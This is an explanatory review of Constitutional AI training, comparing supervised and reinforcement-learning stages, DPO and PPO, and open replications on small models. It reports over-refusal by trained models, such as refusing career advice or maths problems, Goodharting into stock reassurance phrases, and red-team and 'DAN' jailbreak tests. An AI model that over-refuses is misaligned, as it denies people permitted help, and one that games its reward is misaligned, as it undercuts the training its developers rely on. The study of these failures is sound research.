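If β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow by a factor of e^12, or about 160,000, for d to reach 1.2. This requires only a small change per token, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers are 100 tokens long, a change of about 6% per token is enough. The formula constrains only the difference between the two answers, so the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

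Standard DPO uses hard labels, so it discards the confidence that proved valuable in 2022. The loss can use soft labels instead, as the hybrid preference model's did, but *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) points out a drawback. When two answers are labelled equally good, this loss pushes their relative probabilities back towards those of the starting model, although a tie gives no reason to change anything. The paper's alternative multiplies the gap between the two answers in the loss by 2q − 1, where q is the soft label. A label of 0.98 counts almost fully, a label of 0.60 has a multiplier of only 0.2, and a tie has no effect. With AI labels from PaLM 2 L, this produced better answers than hard labels, especially when most labels were only moderately confident.

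### Fresh answers or a fixed set of pairs

PPO and DPO share an objective in theory, but they learn from different text. In PPO, the assistant writes new answers throughout training, and the preference model scores them. If the assistant starts adding a sentence of reassurance to every refusal, that sentence raises or lowers the next reward. Overtrained RL-CAI models did pick up such stock phrases. In standard DPO, the preference pairs are fixed before training starts, so if the assistant develops a habit that appears in none of them, the loss can't directly correct it.

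Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated this difference in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO and varied how often the latest version of the model wrote new pairs. For ordinary user requests, the same reward model ranked the answers in every run. They also ran GRPO, which always uses fresh answers. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length, and Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

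| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, new pairs every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, new pairs every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Training on fixed pairs achieved less than half of the available gain on AlpacaEval and somewhat more than half on Math500. When the answers were reasonably recent, the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less. The experiment didn't test harmlessness, where the size of the gap may differ because a model may have less to discover.

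There is a theoretical reason to expect some gap. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how the range of answers a model samples improves during training, and proves that a method limited to pairs from the starting model can need exponentially more data. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a related failure on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. As DPO training continued on fixed pairs, the model kept getting better at identifying which of two held-out answers people preferred, but the quality of the answers it wrote peaked and then declined.

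The longer procedure may have advantages besides freshness. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) concluded from controlled experiments that an explicit preference model is a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round. His method trains a preference model, then uses its probabilities as soft labels on fixed pairs. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used an explicit reward model for their fixed pairs, and those still lagged far behind, so freshness and an explicit preference model probably both matter.

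The quality of the comparisons can matter more than the choice of algorithm. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), one earlier study found an 8% improvement from better preference data and only 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO.

A replication that uses DPO on fixed pairs is therefore a weaker version of the 2022 reinforcement-learning stage. If its gain is small, the cause could be the fixed pairs more than the AI feedback. The source of the pairs can also inflate the gain. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) paired an answer from the model being trained with one from a separate teacher model, because this worked better than pairing two answers from the same model. Training on such pairs can teach the model to write more like the teacher, which SL-CAI could not learn from comparing two of its own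 answers.

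## Harmlessness and helpfulness ratings of the two stages in 2022

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare SL-CAI and RL-CAI with each other and with the two RLHF models. The crowdworkers judged RL-CAI the least harmful of the four. It is harder to say how much of that is due to AI feedback.

### The comparison tests

The workers rated 24 snapshots, which are copies of models saved during training. Some came from different points in the same 52-billion-parameter training run, and others were smaller models. The workers made 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness. They wrote the human side of every conversation themselves, so the conversations resembled the training data without repeating it.

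Spread evenly over 24 snapshots, these totals come to about 680 harmlessness choices per snapshot. By a rough calculation, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two snapshots is then about 36 Elo points for harmlessness and 32 for helpfulness. With a gap of 36 points, the higher-rated snapshot wins about 55% of comparisons. The true margins are probably wider, because this calculation treats every choice as independent. In Bai and colleagues' April data, a typical conversation contained about four choices, all made by the same worker.

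The scores also can't be compared with those from April, because the new workers came from a different company, Surge AI, and were instructed to break ties against evasive answers. The harmlessness gap between the helpful RLHF model and HH RLHF was much smaller than in April, and the team suspected that this instruction was the reason.

### How the four models ranked

SL-CAI was less harmful than the helpful RLHF model but more harmful than HH RLHF. The new instruction probably lowered HH RLHF's score, so on harmlessness alone SL-CAI may have been further behind HH RLHF than the difference in their scores.

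SL-CAI was also less helpful than both RLHF models. This is a little surprising, since it learned to be helpful by copying the helpful RLHF model's answers. Some of the loss may come from its training examples, many of which were revisions written under principles that never mention helpfulness. SL-CAI was more helpful and more harmless than the raw pretrained model, but the pretrained model had not been trained to act as an assistant.

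RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and both RLHF models. Bai and colleagues plotted these results without tabulating the Elo scores, so any figure for the gap is approximate. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI website, puts RL-CAI roughly 120 Elo points above HH RLHF on harmlessness. If that is about right, workers would have preferred RL-CAI to HH RLHF in two out of three harmlessness comparisons.

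Bai and colleagues trained two versions of RL-CAI, one with chain-of-thought labels and one without. The chain-of-thought version seemed slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless. Differences that small could be noise. Even if they are real, chain of thought may not be the cause, because that version also used a different feedback model and clamped labels.

### Does the gap depend on model size?

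The team plotted scores for several model sizes but did not discuss whether the gap between SL-CAI and RL-CAI changes with size. Other Anthropic work from the same year gives some reason to think that size matters more for reinforcement learning than for lighter methods. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. RLHF models became harder to provoke as size increased, according to a preference model's scores, but models that were only prompted with fourteen sample conversations showed no such trend.

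That is only weak evidence about SL-CAI, which was fine-tuned on far more than a handful of examples. The workers' own reports of how well their attacks succeeded also showed no clear trend with model size for any type of model.

In April, Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. They warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This matters for the open replications of Constitutional AI, most of which use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

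### Scores over the course of training

For the 52-billion-parameter models, workers rated snapshots taken throughout the reinforcement-learning runs. The RL-CAI curves start from SL-CAI, which the team set to zero on both scales. The RLHF curves start from the pretrained model, which is lower on both. An RL-CAI snapshot's score therefore directly measures what the second stage had added by that point.

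RL-CAI became much more harmless and also more helpful during training, while the harmlessness scores of the two RLHF models declined later in training. Bai and colleagues thought the helpful RLHF model was becoming more willing to assist with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. They suspected that HH RLHF was becoming more evasive, and workers had instructions to mark down evasive responses. RL-CAI's lead over HH RLHF therefore depends partly on which HH RLHF snapshot is used for comparison.

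Another of the team's plots avoids this problem by showing every snapshot from every 52-billion-parameter run, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. It roughly outlines each method's Pareto frontier, the snapshots that no other snapshot from that method beats on one score without scoring lower on the other. At a given level of helpfulness, the RL-CAI snapshots were less harmful than the RLHF ones.

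In its April 2023 policy summary, Anthropic described the result in this plot as a "Pareto improvement", with the new method both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF. In the original paper, Bai and colleagues wrote more cautiously that RL-CAI did very well on harmlessness "without a great cost" to helpfulness, which suggests that there was some cost.

The plot is good evidence about how AI feedback compares with human feedback, but weaker evidence about the two stages, because SL-CAI appears only as the point where the RL-CAI curves begin. The team could have traced a curve for supervised training by fine-tuning several models on different proportions of revisions and ordinary helpful answers. Without that curve, it is unclear how much of the improved trade-off a better supervised mixture could have achieved.

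### The absolute harmfulness score

Elo scores are relative, so even the top model might be quite harmful. Bai and colleagues therefore also rated harmfulness on an absolute scale from 0 (least harmful) to 4 (most harmful). They chose 64 red-team prompts kept out of training, sampled 256 answers to each, and had a fine-tuned language model score every conversation.

By this score, the helpful RLHF model became more harmful during training, while HH RLHF and both versions of RL-CAI became steadily less harmful. Since RL-CAI started from SL-CAI, this is a second sign that reinforcement learning reduced the harm that remained after the supervised stage. These ratings were collected without the instruction about evasiveness, so if RL-CAI had beaten SL-CAI only by being more pleasant and forthcoming, there would have been no reason for the absolute score to fall.

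The language model learned this score from the red-teaming project, where Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to rate how well they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. A worker's success may differ from how dangerous the answer was. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, so their personal standards had a large influence on the ratings.

Reviewers often disagreed with the original ratings. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure.

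Bai and colleagues trained the scoring model to minimise squared error, which pushes each prediction towards the average rating for similar conversations. Because the workers' ratings clustered at 0 and 4, a predicted score of 2 could mean either that the answer was moderately harmful or that half of the workers would have claimed complete success and the other half no success.

Sampling 256 answers per prompt removes most of the randomness in a model's output, but it doesn't reduce the error from testing on only 64 hand-picked prompts. The steady direction of the curves is therefore more trustworthy than any particular value on them.

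The choice of measure can change which model looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3. One evaluator rated 4.4% of Llama 2's answers and 1.9% of Llama 3's as harmful, while another reversed the order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. Human labels showed hardly any difference between the models. But when the team compared a weak attack method with a very strong one, all eight evaluators ranked the two in the same order.

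Large differences tend to appear on both measures, as RL-CAI's improvement over SL-CAI does in the workers' choices and the absolute score. Small differences may depend on the measure used, so the comparison between RL-CAI with and without chain of thought deserves much less confidence.

### What differed besides the AI feedback

These comparisons don't show which part of the second stage made the model less harmful, because every pair of models except the two RLHF models differs in more than one way.

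| Models compared | Less harmful model | What differed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful RLHF and HH RLHF | HH RLHF | Human harmlessness comparisons |
| HH RLHF and RL-CAI | RL-CAI | Source of the harmlessness comparisons; starting model |
| SL-CAI and RL-CAI | RL-CAI | AI harmlessness comparisons; human helpfulness comparisons; about 965,000 more prompts; reinforcement learning itself |

Bai and colleagues used the same prompts in every reinforcement-learning run, so the extra prompts can't explain why RL-CAI was rated above HH RLHF. The different starting models might explain some of the gap. The workers' instruction might too, because HH RLHF was trained on the preferences of people who rewarded evasive answers and then rated by people who penalised them. The results show that AI labels could replace this particular set of human harmlessness labels without making the assistant more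 harmful, but not that they would beat human labels collected under the new instruction.

The comparison between SL-CAI and RL-CAI leaves more questions open, but the human helpfulness labels are unlikely to have caused the drop in harmfulness. The helpful RLHF model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and it became more harmful as training continued. If anything, the labels pushed RL-CAI toward harmfulness, and something else in the second stage more than offset that effect.

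The helpfulness labels probably explain why RL-CAI became more helpful than SL-CAI, and a later experiment at Anthropic supports this. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained 175-billion-parameter assistants using AI feedback based on a very short constitution, in essence an instruction to the feedback model to choose whatever was best for humanity. One assistant's preference model was trained only on 97,706 AI comparisons, while another's was trained on those plus an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness. Both assistants had the same starting point and training prompts.

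The assistant trained without human helpfulness labels became steadily less helpful, while the one trained with them became both more helpful and more harmless. The comparison with 2022 is inexact because the constitution was different and the second preference model had twice as much data. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute RL-CAI's gain in helpfulness to AI feedback about harm.

The additional prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation, because nobody fine-tuned an SL-CAI model on revised answers to the extra red-team prompts. Bai and colleagues did run a similar control in April, when they tested fresher human comparisons against an equal amount of other data. However, SL-CAI had already learned from several revisions for each red-team prompt, so revised answers to more prompts might have added little.

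### Preference model or reinforcement learning?

Another possibility is that most of the improvement came from the preference model, and that reinforcement learning was just one way of using it. Ganguli and colleagues tested an alternative called rejection sampling, in which a model prompted with sample conversations wrote sixteen answers and a preference model selected the least harmful. The assistant itself was not trained with reinforcement learning. At 52 billion parameters, rejection sampling gave the same harmlessness scores as RLHF with the same preference model.

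The result somewhat overstates how well rejection sampling works, because the preference model that chose the answers also scored them, and the chosen answers tended to be evasive. Even so, it suggests an experiment that would have been informative in December. The team could have had SL-CAI write sixteen answers to each prompt, kept the ones that the hybrid preference model scored highest, and fine-tuned on those. If the resulting model had matched RL-CAI, its performance would have indicated that RL-CAI's improvement came from the comparisons rather than from the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The experiment would also have shown whether supervised training can make use of the extra prompts.

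### Leaving out the supervised stage

The 2022 team never ran the second stage without the first, but Kundu and colleagues later did. They started from a helpful RLHF model partway through its training and used a preference model much like the one from 2022, with the same harmlessness principles, chain-of-thought labels and clamping. The assistant became less harmful during training, as measured by the absolute score.

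A supervised stage is therefore not strictly necessary, at least for a model of 175 billion parameters that can already follow instructions. But Kundu and colleagues left it out to compare constitutions more cleanly, and they didn't train a matching assistant that started from SL-CAI, so their result leaves open whether the supervised stage would have made training faster or the final assistant better.

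A test of both stages needs four models: one with neither stage, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports such a test for a different safety method, on a model that handles images as well as text. Its supervised stage teaches the model to reflect on an answer and revise it according to a written policy. The researchers measured how often the model stayed safe under three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training).

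| Training | Average safety rate, three attacks | Safety rate, hardest reported attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 43.9% | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.6% | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Both | Near 100% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the average safety rate by 37.7 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was already 90.2%, so reinforcement learning could add at most 9.8 points, about a quarter as much. Likewise, the gap between SL-CAI and RL-CAI measures what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already learned to decline harmful requests, and it may badly understate what reinforcement learning could do alone.

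On the attack where reinforcement learning alone did poorly, adding it after fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe answers from 9.5% to 3.0%. This gain is small in percentage points, but it matters because it eliminated about two-thirds of the unsafe answers that remained after fine-tuning.

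## Evasive refusals and formulaic replies at each stage

The harmlessness ratings of December 2022 depended partly on how a model declined requests. A harmless reply can still have any of three faults. An evasive refusal, such as "I can't answer that", declines a request without engaging with it. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A model that answers a question about bomb-making with a curt apology is evasive, but it hasn't over-refused. A formulaic reply engages with the request, but with a lecture or stock phrases that would fit almost any prompt.

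Automatic tests can easily confuse these faults. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a judge of harmfulness with a judge of compliance on the same fine-tuned models. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, so some answers were neither refusals nor harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a judge built for safety tests was right on 98% of 120 validation examples, but it counted replies that refused and then offered generic suggestions as compliance. On harmless requests, its agreement with human labels was only 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for a judge with stricter criteria. An ordinary safety judge would therefore probably miss many evasive replies.

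### Why the human labels rewarded evasion

In the April study, workers picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn. If one answer is a canned refusal and the other carefully explains why the request is dangerous, only the explanation contains anything that could do harm, so a worker will tend to pick it. The canned refusal then enters the data as the better answer.

Bai and colleagues wrote that this data taught models what to avoid, but not how to respond in a sophisticated way after the first turn. They wanted a model that behaves like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. In early versions of the task, they had asked workers to pick the less harmful answer. Some workers found this confusing while also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and made mistakes.

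Canned refusals are also easy to learn, because the model only has to recognise harmful requests and can then give the same one-sentence reply to all of them. If people treat refusal as the least harmful answer, the model has little room to improve on it.

HH RLHF was trained on these labels, but the December raters marked evasive replies down. Bai and colleagues therefore suspected that the model was becoming more evasive when its harmlessness rating fell late in training. They published no count of evasive replies, but the absolute harmfulness score, which did not penalize evasion, kept improving. If HH RLHF had been giving more dangerous answers, both measures should have worsened.

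### Sample replies from the two stages

Bai and colleagues described the revised answers as "rarely evasive" and RL-CAI as "virtually never evasive". The paper gives no counts of evasive answers for either, so these phrases are not enough to show an improvement from one stage to the next. In addition, the first phrase describes SL-CAI's training data, which the helpful RLHF model wrote, and the paper prints no replies from SL-CAI itself.

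Both stages probably avoided evasive replies because neither used the human harmlessness labels. In the supervised stage, the helpful RLHF model had never been trained on those labels, so it was unlikely to write canned refusals when it revised its answers. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the feedback model chose between answers from SL-CAI, which was trained on those revisions.

HH RLHF answered the question about stealing from a grocery store with "I'm sorry. I won't respond". The first revision advised against theft and suggested alternatives in 37 words. RL-CAI's reply covered the same ground in 96 words, adding that it cared about the user's wellbeing and was there to offer support. The reply was more emotional than the revision, but no less evasive.

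HH RLHF also over-refused. When asked about the best career path for a woman, it said it was unable to respond, while RL-CAI gave ordinary career advice. But HH RLHF did give sensible answers to questions about depression and domestic abuse.

When asked "Can you trust Asians?", RL-CAI condemned the question as offensive, urged the user to learn about racism and suggested therapy. Anthropic's earlier assistants had also recommended therapy too readily, so replacing the human labels did not entirely remove that tendency. At least four RL-CAI replies in the appendix contain "I'm here to support you", which suits the two about abuse better than the one about shoplifting.

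### Stock phrases in overtrained models

Too much reinforcement learning made these habits worse. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained RL-CAI models could be too harsh, or could add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-team prompts. One model correctly rejected the idea that white people are superior to other races, but then told the user, who had not asked for comfort, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

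The team called this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. The preference model probably scored reassuring replies slightly too high, and reinforcement learning amplified the error. In the April test, the two preference models' scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples.

The formula behind DPO shows how strongly training can favour a phrase that scores slightly higher. If training maximised its objective perfectly, it would multiply the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δr/λ), where Δr is the difference between their scores. With λ at 0.001, a phrase that raises the score by only 0.01 points would have its odds of being used multiplied by about 22,000. If SL-CAI used the phrase in one reply out of a thousand, the final model would use it in about 96%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, which helps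 explain why the problem grows with overtraining.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to use a phrase about as often as the training examples do, but those examples can still be formulaic. The words "strongly advise against" appear in two of the five worked examples that guided the revisions, in the wifi revision, and in three of the four grocery revisions.

To reduce formulaic replies, Bai and colleagues used principles that discouraged preachy answers, varied the principles, and trained on soft or clamped labels. They judged the effects by reading samples and did not report how often stock phrases appeared with and without each change.

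Rewriting a few principles may have only a limited effect, because each comparison uses one randomly chosen principle. Suppose a preachy answer gets a label of 0.6 under thirteen of the sixteen principles and 0.4 under the three that discourage preaching. The average label is 0.56. The best score gap then falls from 0.4 to 0.25 points, but the preachy answer still scores higher. Reversing the preference would require much lower labels under those three principles, which clamping prevents, or similar wording in more of the principles.

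### Over-refusal before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI researchers later measured what the 2022 team had not. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, compared human safety labels with rules that a language model graded. For the human version, annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, and the team trained a preference model on the results. For the other version, the grader estimated whether specific statements were true of an answer, such as "contains judgmental language". The total reward was:

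R = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here r is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability based on the grader's judgments, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the team generated answers of known quality and applied a penalty whenever a better answer did not score at least one point higher than a worse one. The team used the grades directly in the reward, whereas Constitutional AI first trains a preference model on AI judgments.

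Both versions began with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers. The results below are for the study's medium-sized models.

| Safety training | Stage | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | After SFT | 90.9% | 88.7% | 53.9% |
| Human labels | After reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
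| AI-graded rules | After SFT | 89.7% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| AI-graded rules | After reinforcement learning | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

(The paper's appendix has the headings for safety and over-refusal the wrong way round. Its main results make the correct order clear.)

Reinforcement learning with human labels almost eliminated unsafe answers, but over-refusal rose from 11.3% to 24.7%. With AI-graded rules, unsafe answers fell from 10.3% to 5.5% and over-refusal fell from 10.0% to 6.3%. Most of these figures have standard errors of between one and two points, so the rise in over-refusal under human labels is almost certainly not noise, though the fall under AI-graded rules could be.

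Reinforcement learning can therefore make over-refusal much worse, depending on the reward. In a further experiment, Mu and colleagues kept the human-trained preference model and the same supervised starting point, but added the graded rules to the reward. Over-refusal after reinforcement learning was 8.3% instead of 24.7%, while unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 3.8%.

The human data had a gap much like the one in Anthropic's April data. In the team's first run, the model refused every acceptable request in the test set. Only a third of the training data for acceptable requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the preference model had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance caused the over-refusal even though safety data made up only 1% of the preference model's training set. The team added examples of bad refusals to the data before training the model in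 the table, but that model still over-refused a quarter of the time.

These automatic tests may favour the rules because they use the same kinds of graded statements as the training. In a check on larger models, researchers from the team labelled answers without knowing which model had written them. The model trained on human labels over-refused in 15.3% of cases, compared with 3.0% for the model trained on AI-graded rules. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the model trained on human labels apologised and declined, while the other answered.

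The column on refusal style doesn't measure progress against evasion. OpenAI's policy for criminal requests called for a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help, with no explanation, while Anthropic told its raters to mark down such replies. Both companies considered judgmental language a fault.

### What supervised examples add to the reward

Mu and colleagues also trained models without the supervised safety examples, without the rules, and without either. All four models below went through reinforcement learning with the helpfulness preference model.

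| Supervised safety examples | Rules in the reward | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Yes | No | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| No | Yes | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

The rules produced most of the gain in safety. When the team added them without the supervised examples, the model refused 11.2% of acceptable requests. With the examples, it refused 6.3% and was about as safe. Supervised training seems to have helped the model distinguish harmful requests from acceptable ones before the reward encouraged it to refuse.

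The examples had much less lasting effect on style. After supervised fine-tuning, 56.2% of refusals had the ideal form. Reinforcement learning without the rules reduced this to zero, presumably because the helpfulness score did not reward that form.

The supervised examples in this study included good answers to acceptable requests close to the safety boundary. Without such examples, supervised training can cause severe over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to harmless wording inside harmful prompts. For example, a model fine-tuned to refuse a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents may also learn to refuse harmless requests to get documents from a filing cabinet.

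Researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose safety training had been removed, on refusals mixed with about 22,000 general instructions. Its refusal rate on a hard set of harmless prompts rose from 16.8% to 99.9%, and it refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems. Replacing the general instructions with 248 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones prevented far more of these refusals. The model then refused 59.2% of the hard harmless prompts and 1.0% of the mathematics problems.

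SL-CAI also learned from a mixture of red-team prompts and ordinary helpful requests, so it may have faced a milder version of this risk. Its revised answers included reasons for objecting, which should have made canned refusals less likely. But a model trained to object to harmful requests can also lecture people who make harmless ones. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss many of those lectures.

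## Open replications on small models

Anyone who trains an SL-CAI model can test it before and after the second stage, using the same prompts and sampling as many answers as their compute allows. Open replications could fill some of the gaps in the 2022 results this way, though most use small models and DPO on fixed preference pairs. Some also don't test the model after the supervised stage, so readers can't tell how much of the final gain came from each stage.

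### Mistral 7B before and after DPO

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, applied the method to Mistral 7B in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). It used the instruction-tuned version of Mistral in place of the helpful RLHF model because that version followed instructions well and had few guardrails. The model answered about 42,600 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, criticised its answers using the 2022 principles, and rewrote them.

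The team first fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B on revised answers to half of the prompts, mixed with UltraChat, a public collection of helpful conversations. They then ran DPO on pairs from the other 21,300 prompts, mixed with UltraFeedback, a public set of general preference pairs.

To test safety, the team read answers to ten red-team prompts held out of training and counted how many avoided harmful content. They repeated the test with a jailbreak that tells the model to act as "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), and with a system prompt asking for inoffensive, legal answers.

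| Training | Plain prompts | Safety prompt | Jailbreak | Jailbreak and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT and DPO, no revisions | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| SFT with revisions | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| SFT with revisions, then DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |

DPO changed none of the four counts. This compares the two stages directly, but a large difference can go undetected with only ten prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of ten safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. A score of 10/10 is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to one in four. To rule out a failure rate above 1% by the same standard, the team would have needed about 300 prompts with no failures.

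If the supervised model failed on 5% of prompts and DPO cut that to 1%, a fivefold improvement, both models would still score 10/10 in 54% of such tests. Scores in the jailbreak column could rise or fall, but a score of 5/10 is compatible with any true rate from about 19% to 81%.

The test is barely large enough to show that the revisions helped. If they had made no difference, a split as uneven as 10/10 against 5/10 would occur about 3% of the time.

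The team also trained a version that declines requests sarcastically, in the style of xAI's chatbot Grok. DPO raised this version's jailbreak score from 7/10 to 9/10, and from 8/10 to 10/10 with the safety prompt added. That could easily be luck, because if the two models were equally safe, the DPO model would still score at least two points higher without the safety prompt nearly 30% of the time. Hugging Face recommended the supervised model anyway, because the DPO model seemed over-trained and too snarky in further testing.

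### Revisions paired with original answers

In the original 2022 method, the SL-CAI model generated both answers in each pair and a feedback model chose between them. Hugging Face dropped the feedback model and always labeled the revised answer as chosen and the first answer as rejected, so a single round of critique and revision supplied data for both stages. Moodley and Kapros (2025), in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, reused this recipe on the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 and called it a "handy cheat" that saves computation. They left evaluation to a later post.

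The shortcut limits what the model can learn in the second stage. The chosen answers come from the same source as the ones it has just learned to imitate, so DPO mainly adds the rejected answers, which show behaviour that the supervised stage has already made less common. A pair of answers from SL-CAI might contrast a calm refusal with a preachy one, or a full explanation with a thin one. A revision and its original usually differ much more crudely, in that the revision declines and the original complies. It is therefore not very surprising that DPO added nothing measurable, and the result is weak evidence about AI feedback as used in 2022.

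One advantage of pairing revisions with the original answers is that, if the revision works, every pair contains a safe answer and an unsafe one. Two answers from a model that nearly always refuses to answer rarely differ in this way.

But the revision doesn't always work. If the randomly drawn principle is about gender bias, it doesn't cover advice on shoplifting, so the revised answer may keep that advice. It will still be labeled as the better answer in the pair. In the 2022 method, the feedback model could have detected that the advice was still there.

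The training log in Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, the page for the released DPO model, contains further reasons for caution. Judging by the number of training steps, each pass covered about 66,000 pairs. At most 21,300 could have been revision pairs, so at least two-thirds came from UltraFeedback and the second stage was mostly general preference training.

It also ran for too long. Over three passes, the training loss fell from 0.68 to about 0.03. On held-out pairs, the loss reached its lowest point of 0.50 early in the second pass, then rose to 0.63, not far below the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing. Meanwhile, the model became less likely to produce both the chosen and the rejected answers, especially the rejected ones. The average log-probability fell from about −195 to −295 for chosen answers and from −184 to −330 for rejected ones.

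Developers still use this kind of pair, with more safeguards. In *Thomson* (2026), a project to adapt existing models for national use, human experts corrected some of a model's answers to fit a written constitution, and three open models rewrote others. A judge model then discarded any rewrite that was outdated, too vague or a refusal. Each remaining rewrite became the chosen answer, and the original became the rejected one.

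The *Thomson* team also tried values of 5 and 10 for β, the DPO penalty weight, whereas Hugging Face appears from its log to have used 0.1. At 5, the odds of the chosen answer need to grow by only 27% to reach a score gap of 1.2, compared with 160,000-fold at 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the model to drift. The team also added an ordinary supervised loss, presumably to stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely.

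### Did training on revisions improve MT-Bench?

Hugging Face measured helpfulness with MT-Bench. Supervised training without revisions gave a score of about 6.25. The first addition of revisions raised it to about 6.38, and scores kept rising as the share of revisions grew. The post describes the first addition as 15% of the revision dataset, or about 32,000 examples, but these figures don't match because the whole dataset has only about 42,600 prompts. Scores varied more after DPO, but the team found no sign of a significant loss of helpfulness.

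A gain of 0.13 is too small to mean much by itself. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, so each average comes from 160 judged answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the average is about 0.2. The steady rise with more revisions is better evidence, but the team thought the new model had probably picked up some general skill from the instruction-tuned Mistral that wrote the revisions, which was a strong assistant.

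In March 2024, a user of Hugging Face's training code opened an issue titled "Constitutional AI models do not achieve MT-Bench scores as reported", which was still open in June. A month before that issue was opened, another user had reported that the scripts for both stages failed to apply the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. That fault could lower scores on a conversation test like MT-Bench, though the issue titles don't indicate a connection between the two reports.

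The DPO training seems easier to reproduce. *mistral-7b-dpo-constitutional-ai*, another run of the second stage on the same two datasets, ranked 68.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 67.3% for Hugging Face's own model. But a model that ranks pairs well may still write poor answers, so this does not settle the dispute about MT-Bench.

### Llama 3 8B and looping replies

*Constitution or Collapse?*, by Xue Zhang at Stanford, follows the 2022 design more closely in its second stage. Zhang first taught the pretrained Llama 3 8B to follow instructions, using the public Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. The model then answered Anthropic's red-team prompts, criticised its answers and revised them, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. Zhang dropped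 the 3% of pairs on which GPT-4o could not decide, then ran DPO on about 5,000 pairs.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

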